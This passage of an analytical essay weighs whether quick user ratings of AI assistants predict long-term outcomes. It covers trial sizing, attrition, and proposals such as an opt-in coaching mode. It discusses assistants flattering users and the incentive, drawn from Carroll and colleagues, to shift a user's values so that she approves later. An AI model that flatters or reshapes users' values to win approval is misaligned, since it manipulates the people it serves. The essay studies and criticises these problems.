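Regret scores can understate the difference between two assistants when people don't find out they got bad advice. In an invented example, assistant A leads 30% of people to a bad fund, assistant B leads 10% to one, and finding out raises a person's regret score by 20 points. If everyone in a bad fund finds out, average regret is 4 points higher with A. If only a quarter of them find out, the difference is 1 point, although A's advice is just as bad.

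Regret can also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision. Diotaiuti and colleagues note that people feel more regret when they feel responsible for a choice, or when they came close to a better result. An assistant that tells people what to do might therefore reduce regret without improving their pensions. Familiarity may also affect later ratings. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a four-week trial in which daily support from ChatGPT shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

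One remedy is to ask people about regret twice at the final follow-up. They answer first without new information, then again after the researchers show them how their fund compares with the alternatives, including its fees and expected return. The second answer is a hindsight rating based on more than they happened to notice, and they can still use the information to switch funds.

Adaptation is sometimes a real benefit. A patient who no longer minds a stiff knee has lost less than she feared, and a hedonist would want the trial to record that. But if another treatment would have left her knee flexible, her contentment doesn't show that she got good advice. We need her medical records or the other group's results to judge the advice.

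### How many people?

The number of people needed depends mostly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. They measure the difference, d, in standard deviations of the outcome. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

| Difference in outcome | People per group |
|---|---|
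| 0.8 standard deviations | 25 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |

The first row is close to the difference in utility between Liang and colleagues' two shopping chatbots, so 200 people were more than enough. Real advice is likely to have smaller effects. If regret scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting the 4-point difference between the invented pension assistants requires 390 people per group, and detecting the 1-point difference requires 6,280.

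People also follow advice only partly. Choi and colleagues found that people's final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). Suppose that following the better advice completely would improve outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations. If people get only 37% of that improvement, the difference between groups is 0.074 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 2,870 people per group instead of 390.

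Unreliable measurement raises the number again. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, found a test-retest reliability of 0.71, so about 29% of the variation in scores was noise. With that much noise, the number rises from 390 to about 550.

Measuring people before the conversation can greatly reduce the number of people needed. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation r, adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the required number by 1 - r². A correlation of 0.8, for example, would reduce 1,570 people to about 570. The correlation is likely to be lower with a longer follow-up, which makes the reduction smaller. This adjustment can't be used for regret, because people can't regret a decision before they make it.

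### How many systems?

Even a million people per group wouldn't make up for having too few pairs of systems. Suppose the trial compares ten pairs and finds a trial-level correlation of 0.6 between the differences in ratings and the differences in outcomes. To find the uncertainty, we use Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation into a number with a roughly bell-shaped error:

z = ½ ln((1 + 0.6)/(1 - 0.6)) = 0.693

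95% interval for z = 0.693 ± 1.96/√(10 - 3) = -0.048 to 1.434

Converting back gives an interval of about -0.05 to 0.89 for the correlation, so the ratings could be anywhere from useless to excellent. With 30 pairs and the same observed correlation, the interval would be 0.31 to 0.79.

This calculation ignores measurement error, which lowers the observed correlation on average. If the true differences in outcome between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each group has 390 people, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.81. With 1,600 people per group, it would appear as 0.94.

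A reasonable trial might therefore have 400 raters and 1,600 other people for each system. Ten pairs of systems would need 40,000 people, and 30 pairs would need 120,000. Few universities could run a trial that large, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users could find enough volunteers.

### Practical obstacles

Over two years, many people will stop answering. If most of those who leave regret their choice, the assistant will look better than it is. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a regret score of 60 and the other 800 have a score of 20. The average is 28. If half of the regretful people leave, the average falls to 24.4, which would nearly cancel out the real 4-point difference in the earlier example. Pension records help because researchers can keep using them after people stop answering, provided people agree to this at the start.

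*PRISM-X* (2026) re-recruited 530 people who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset and got their consent to link the new data to the old. A developer could do the same with people who had asked for advice about a decision.

Colleagues may also share their assistants' advice, which would make the groups more alike and cause the trial to underestimate the difference between systems. The researchers could give everyone at a workplace the same system, but then they would need more people, because colleagues tend to have similar pay and pensions. With 20 people per workplace and 5% of the variation in outcomes lying between workplaces, the required number of people rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95.

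Participants need to know that they will get one of several systems and that some may be less useful. Researchers couldn't ethically give people a system known to be dangerous, so the trial can't cover the worst advice. They could let participants change funds without a penalty and offer them a human adviser before any irreversible step. These protections will also reduce the differences between systems.

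The trial needs private information about money or health, but researchers don't have to collect all of it at once. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' software kept participants' browsing histories on their own computers. At the second rating, participants were shown the relevant period and chose whether to share their visits to relevant sites from that time. OpenAI studied emotional conversations by using software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without any person reading them. Both methods protect privacy, but people who refuse to share may differ from those who agree, and automated analysis can misinterpret a conversation.

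Rare severe harms are harder to study than average effects. A trial needs about 23,500 people per group to detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000. Researchers can instead search the transcripts for dangerous replies, which are more common than serious injuries or ruined finances.

Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Their later review found that such replies made up only 0.09% of the total, but 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. A filter protects participants, but the trial then tests a safer product than the public would use. Researchers should therefore include the number of blocked replies in their results.

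The models will be out of date by the time the results arrive. Choi and colleagues, for example, ran their experiment in spring 2024 with two of OpenAI's leading models and released their paper in August 2026. A one-off decision makes this easier to manage, because the developer only has to keep a model unchanged for the few weeks in which people choose a fund, and the follow-up can continue after the model is no longer available. When a new model comes out, the researchers can add it and its predecessor as another pair, and use the pair's ratings to predict its outcomes before they are known.

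### Cheaper versions

The easiest step would be to add ratings to an experiment like Choi and colleagues'. Researchers can score a portfolio's expected return and risk on the day somebody chooses it, so they could compare several systems in weeks. This would show whether the advice people rated highest led them to better choices, but not how they feel about their pensions later.

Existing data from Luettgau and colleagues' trial might also give a first estimate of the trial-level association. The trial used nine versions of GPT-4o's instructions and collected both early ratings and later well-being scores, so the nine average ratings could be compared with the nine average changes in well-being. The estimate would be imprecise, especially as eight versions were the same model with fairly similar instructions.

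A developer could also keep a small random group of users, called a holdout group, on an old model after releasing a new one. Online platforms already run similar long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. A holdout gives only one comparison, though, and the developer has to keep some people on a model it may believe is worse.

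Several developers and universities could reach 30 pairs by pooling their trials, so that none of them has to recruit 120,000 people alone. Each would run a few pairs, using the same rating question, outcomes and follow-up dates as the others. Sigerson and colleagues say that few platforms have enough long experiments of their own to learn good short-term measures from them, and that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

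Developers are starting to take some interest in later outcomes. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) addresses how to measure AI's influence on a learner's progress over time, beyond a final exam. Education is also a natural place to test ratings, since schools already record students' marks for years.

### What would count against the rating?

The researchers should decide before the trial starts what result would count as failure. One possible rule is that ratings fail as a general guide to pension advice if the results rule out a trial-level correlation of 0.5 or higher. With 30 pairs and an observed correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval is about -0.27 to 0.44, so the ratings would fail. With ten pairs, even an observed correlation of zero gives an interval of -0.63 to 0.63, so the result would be inconclusive.

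A single clear reversal should also count against the ratings. Suppose people strongly prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that challenges them, but users of the agreeable assistant end up at least 0.1 standard deviations worse off, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Developers then shouldn't use ratings to choose between an agreeable assistant and a challenging one, even if ratings correctly predicted which assistant left users better off in the other 29 pairs.

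Sometimes ratings will differ even though outcomes don't. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations didn't differ. If the pension trial gave the same result with narrow confidence intervals, a developer could still use the ratings to learn which assistant people enjoy using, but not as evidence that it leads to better pensions.

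The trial should also report how often choosing the higher-rated system would have been a mistake, and how much worse the outcome would have been. An overall rate of agreement can hide these mistakes. Netflix's early and late results agreed 95% of the time, but *PROXIMA* (2026) gives the precision for launch decisions as 79%, so about one in five of the changes that looked worth launching after 14 days no longer did after 63. Agreement was higher overall because most changes weren't worth launching on either date. A developer who uses ratings to pick the next assistant should care most about errors among the systems that look good enough to release.

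## What could be used instead of quick ratings, and who should decide?

A developer who learned that ratings were a poor guide to career advice would still need something else to train the next model on. Every replacement costs more to collect than a thumbs up and can fail in its own way. Someone also has to decide what the assistant should aim for instead, which developers have largely left to raters' tastes.

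### Asking raters something else

The easiest change is to reword the question while keeping the same raters and pairs of replies. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMs as Oracles*, a study of "oracular" replies, which give the user an interpretation, a decision or a finished script. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, a reply telling her to do one is oracular, even if it includes good evidence, but a reply that only gives her facts about PhD programmes is not.

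The researchers took prompts that had received an oracular reply and had a language model write a less oracular reply to each. They then trained four small open models to favour the new replies, using direct preference optimisation on 6,821 examples. The researchers had decided which kind of reply was better, and no rater chose between the old and new replies at this stage.

Next, 198 people recruited online each compared ten pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair from the original model and one from the retrained model. One group chose the reply they preferred. The researchers asked the other group to imagine that they wanted to think the situation through and interpret it for themselves, and to choose the reply that would suit them in that case. The first group chose the less oracular reply 46% of the time, and the second group chose it 53% of the time.

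The shift was small, with the less oracular reply going from 0.16 behind to 0.12 ahead on the Bradley-Terry scale. Even the second group chose the more oracular reply 47% of the time, although the question nearly described the quality that the researchers had trained into the other one.

The 53% is also barely distinguishable from an even split (p = 0.048), and the test seems to treat all the choices as independent, although each person made ten. The difference between the groups is better supported, at about three standard errors if the groups were equal in size and the choices independent. So the wording probably changed people's choices, but it's unclear whether most people preferred the less oracular reply even when they were thinking about their own reasoning.

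The retrained models may have written worse replies. A public reward model gave the lowest scores to the versions that had become least oracular, though that could also reflect the reward model's bias toward immediate answers. Or perhaps a firm answer helps people think. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, if an assistant tells the café asker to keep her job, she may notice that she is disappointed.

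Changing the question raters are asked is easy, but whoever writes it has a great deal of influence over the result. Rewarding replies that help people reach their own view could favour an assistant that answers every question with another question, which may not help someone who has already hesitated over a café for ten years. The raters in this experiment were also judging other people's problems, and nobody measured whether the replies that sounded less authoritative left anyone better off.

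A developer might not need new ratings. Cheng and colleagues found that adding a line to the prompt saying that the user wanted to work the matter out herself made replies less oracular by about as much as retraining did. When they had models infer the user's goal instead, three commercial models predicted in roughly half of cases that she wanted a fast answer. Asking her would be more reliable, but it would add a question to the exchange.

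### Giving people time

Developers could also pay raters to think for longer, but this may be no more accurate than spending the same money on more quick ratings. Suppose a considered judgement takes fifteen minutes and picks the reply that serves the user better 65% of the time, while a quick one takes a minute and is right 55% of the time. The same money buys either one considered judgement or fifteen quick ones. If the quick raters make independent mistakes, a majority of the fifteen will also be right about 65% of the time.

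But if flattery sways most quick raters the same way, so that each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of fifteen will be right about 35% of the time, and adding more quick votes will make the result worse. These numbers are invented, but the money is probably better spent on questions where raters are likely to share a bias, such as those about quarrels and business plans, while quick raters handle recipes.

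Asking users to rate an answer again later costs less than paying for deliberation, and by then the answer may have had consequences. In a small study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, trust often fell within two days. However, a second rating still can't correct a mistake the user never discovers.

Cheng and colleagues had 52 people upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories, 140,834 messages in total, so that they could reflect on more than a single reply. The participants saw how often they had asked the AI to tell them what to think or do and how often for help working something out. Only 12 had correctly identified their most common kind of request beforehand. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would ideally like, while 25 said the amount was about right. For personal questions, 22 leaned towards an AI that would help them reach their own conclusion, 6 leaned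 towards one that would tell them what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

These answers look like considered preferences, and they differ from what people ask for in the moment. They may also flatter the participants a little, since "Help me work it out myself" sounds more admirable than "Tell me what to think or do", and few people like to see themselves as dependent on a chatbot. One participant said they ask AI to decide things during stressful periods and go back to deciding alone when life calms down. Both choices might be sensible, so it isn't obvious that a preference stated calmly, while looking at charts, should override requests made under stress. Infante and colleagues' doubts about purified preferences apply here too, since reflection may remove mistakes without leaving one correct answer.

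### Training on how things turned out

A more ambitious plan is to ask people months later how things went and reward the kinds of answer that preceded good reports. These reports are expensive, and each one gives very little information about the answer. Suppose one answer improves a later outcome by 0.1 standard deviations compared with another. If we pick one person who received each, the person with the better answer will report the better outcome only about 53% of the time. A reward model would need an enormous number of such comparisons to learn much.

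A less obvious problem remains even with unlimited data. An assistant can get a good report from someone by helping her get what she wants or by changing what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may bring more reward than nagging her to eat vegetables. Alice then eats badly, feels fine about it and sincerely approves of the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

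The café version needs no false statements either. The invented scores below show how good two years would be for the asker, first by her current values and then by the values she would hold after two years of hearing how admirable independence is.

| What the assistant does | Score by today's values | Score by the later values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Helps her plan and leaves her values alone | 6 | 3 |
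| Persuades her to love the café life | 2 | 9 |

She later reports a 6 if the assistant helps her plan, because she still judges by today's values, and a 9 if it persuades her, because she then judges by her new ones. Training on later approval therefore favours persuasion, which is the worst of the three by the values she had when she asked. Simulated hindsight wouldn't prevent this, because she isn't mistaken about how the café turned out.

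Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF resembles this arrangement, since raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. But a single reply has little time to change anyone's values. Suppose that persuading her annoys her, which lowers her approval by 12 points in the first month, but raises it by one point in every month after that. The assistant then loses 7 points over six months but gains 11 over two years. Measuring later outcomes therefore encourages lasting influence, though it also discourages tricks whose effects wear off and can remove bad incentives, such as the one to supply clickbait.

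Judging everything by her initial values would correctly favour planning over persuasion in the table, but the same rule can fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who currently endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If his initial values set the reward, the chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot. People often go to a therapist or a teacher partly to change what they care about.

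Carroll and colleagues also propose a unanimity rule similar to Bernheim and Rangel's. The assistant may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no assistant, by every set of values she could come to hold. In the table, planning passes (6 against 4, and 3 against 2) and persuasion fails. The rule can forbid nearly everything. In their example, an AI could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. His present self never wants to see conspiracy material, but the later self he might become always does. Both selves' values count, even though the later self doesn't exist yet, so the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. They compare eight objectives and find faults in each.

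This is theory, and the examples are deliberately simple. There is a little evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects what people want from it. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed conversations from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and found that 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic version sought an oracular answer, compared with 4.4% of messages to the neutral one. In the sycophantic group, the share rose over the three weeks. The overall share was about the same (5.5%) for the version that challenged people, so flattery isn't the only cause. A change in what people request also doesn't establish that their values have changed.

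Developers can reduce the danger by using outcomes that persuasion alone can't improve, such as pension fees or missed rent payments, though these leave out much of what people care about. They can also use later reports only for testing, not for training. An assistant could still change people's values for other reasons, but training wouldn't reward it for doing so.

### A mode that people choose

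Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that every provider should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. They accept that immediate preference is a good target for coding or summarising, but they worry about advice on people's lives, where repeating a pleasant answer can do harm. If a woman asks whether an unanswered text means that a man has lost interest, "he's probably just busy" is a reasonable reply. But if she asks every few days for two months, the same reply may keep her from accepting that he has lost interest, and no rating of a single reply would reveal that harm.

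In the proposed mode, a user chooses whether the assistant should act as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. When it disagrees, it gives a short reason based on her stated goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first is a set of marks for single replies, such as whether a reply keeps sympathy separate from endorsement. The second is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and the third is a direct comparison of how whole conversations worked out for people. The marks for single replies would be surrogates, with all the risks that brings, and Anderson and colleagues agree that someone would have to validate them.

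Nobody has yet tested the mode as a whole, so the proposal rests on argument and on evidence that current systems serve people badly. That evidence is weaker than the paper implies. For example, the paper cites the Luettgau trial as a case where AI advice failed to improve well-being, but the trial also found no lasting harm.

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections.

One objection is that preference training is the right default, because most people want an assistant that is easy to use and doesn't lecture them. Anderson and colleagues accept this and reply that they would keep the default and only add an optional coaching mode. But most people probably never change a default, and a woman who is certain that her café will succeed is unlikely to turn on a coach. The mode would mainly help people who already suspect they need it. Some people like this do seem to exist, since 22 people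 in the study of chat histories leaned towards reaching their own conclusions.

One objection is that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure, or that measuring them is too invasive. The reply is that companies already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits, so voluntary follow-ups with minimal data would be an improvement. This is convincing for testing, because a trial can compare average outcomes in large groups. It is much weaker for training, because the flaws of engagement as a measure don't make a noisier measure good. The proposal's promise of minimal data also conflicts with its other aims. Anderson and colleagues want the mode to detect repeated requests for reassurance, disrupted sleep and growing dependence, which an assistant can't do without remembering a lot about someone's private life.

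**One objection is that the aim is paternalistic.** They answer that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can leave whenever they like, though they admit that labels and defaults can still steer people. This is their best reply, since someone who hires a strict trainer hasn't lost her freedom. But Alice's case shows its limits. If she can switch off the coach as soon as she wants a burger, the mode fails at the very moment she set it up for. If she can't, the company is enforcing her old wishes against her present ones. A short delay before the coach switches off might be a tolerable compromise for food, but less so for something urgent.

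It is also unclear what she has agreed to. A coach that aims at life satisfaction might encourage the café, while one that aims at pleasant days might discourage it. Anderson and colleagues say they needn't commit to one theory of well-being, but whoever sets a training target has to choose some account of it. Anderson and colleagues also ask companies to disclose what each mode optimises for. That disclosure would need to name the specific outcome, since "well-being" alone wouldn't tell her which coach she was getting.

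One objection is that better product design would be enough, because a company could add roles and reminders without retraining anything. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such additions. In the oracle experiments, a line in the prompt did about as well as retraining, which supports the objection. But those tests scored only single replies, and the judge was another language model. Kirk and colleagues also found in simulations that models can stop following written instructions when a user asks for a different manner. A coach should not give in when the user sounds hurt, so it would be useful to compare a prompted coach with a trained one over a long and difficult conversation.

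### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as this is safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a company post from March, describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also lists avoiding sycophancy among the default behaviours.

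That commitment depends on what counts as "non-beneficial". An evening spent planning a café with ChatGPT could be beneficial or not, and the company would need some measure of benefit to tell. The tests that OpenAI released with the post check whether models follow the Model Spec in a range of scenarios. A model could pass all of them and leave its users no better off a year later if the rules were mistaken. Models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example, because OpenAI's rules already prohibited the flattery.

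Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*), it is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. In its announcement, posted online by two employees (Zac and Drake, *Claude’s new constitution*), Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but concedes that Claude may not always live up to it.

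OpenAI, through its project on learning outcomes, and Anthropic, through Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, have both contributed to research that looks beyond immediate ratings. Neither study tests whether a company's written aims improve its users' lives. Testing that would require comparing versions of a model that follow different rules and then finding out how their users fared.

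### The case for deferring to the user

There are strong reasons not to let someone wiser decide what people need, even though ratings can go wrong in many ways.

Users usually have far more information about their own lives than the assistant has. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has full information about someone's situation or what she will do with the answer. A reply that looks like flattery in a transcript may be the encouragement that a capable, timid person has needed for years. Even if the café a user wants to open will probably fail, she is risking her own money and will live with the result. Many people would rather make their own mistakes than live well under supervision, and according to some theories of welfare, making one's own choices is itself part of a good life.

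A company's mistakes also affect far more people than a friend's. A cautious friend might talk one person out of opening a café. If an assistant with hundreds of millions of users leans slightly towards caution, many people may give up plans that would have suited them, and nobody will see how those plans would have turned out. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions. If it trained them to obey only when obeying seemed good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

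Immediate choices also make it harder for a company to dismiss users' objections. A company that claims to serve users' long-term interests can say that people who dislike its product now will be grateful later, and for years nobody can prove it wrong. A bad rating today at least records a complaint in the user's own words or clicks. Relying on present choices also gives a company less reason to spend months reshaping what people want. The alternatives have hardly any record of success, so a developer who abandons ratings now may be exchanging a measure with known faults for an executive's opinion.

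These arguments are strong enough to rule out an assistant that refuses to help with the café because it has decided she would be happier in an office, but they give much less support to training on ratings. A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives her the kind of reply that other people liked, whether or not she would have chosen it. Respecting her choice would mean asking what kind of help she wants and then giving it.

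An assistant can respect her decision and still bring up the rent. It can tell her that her savings would last five months and, if she says she knows and is going ahead, help her choose a name. She might rate that conversation lower than one that went straight to the names, but the decision would still be hers, and she would know more about what she was deciding.
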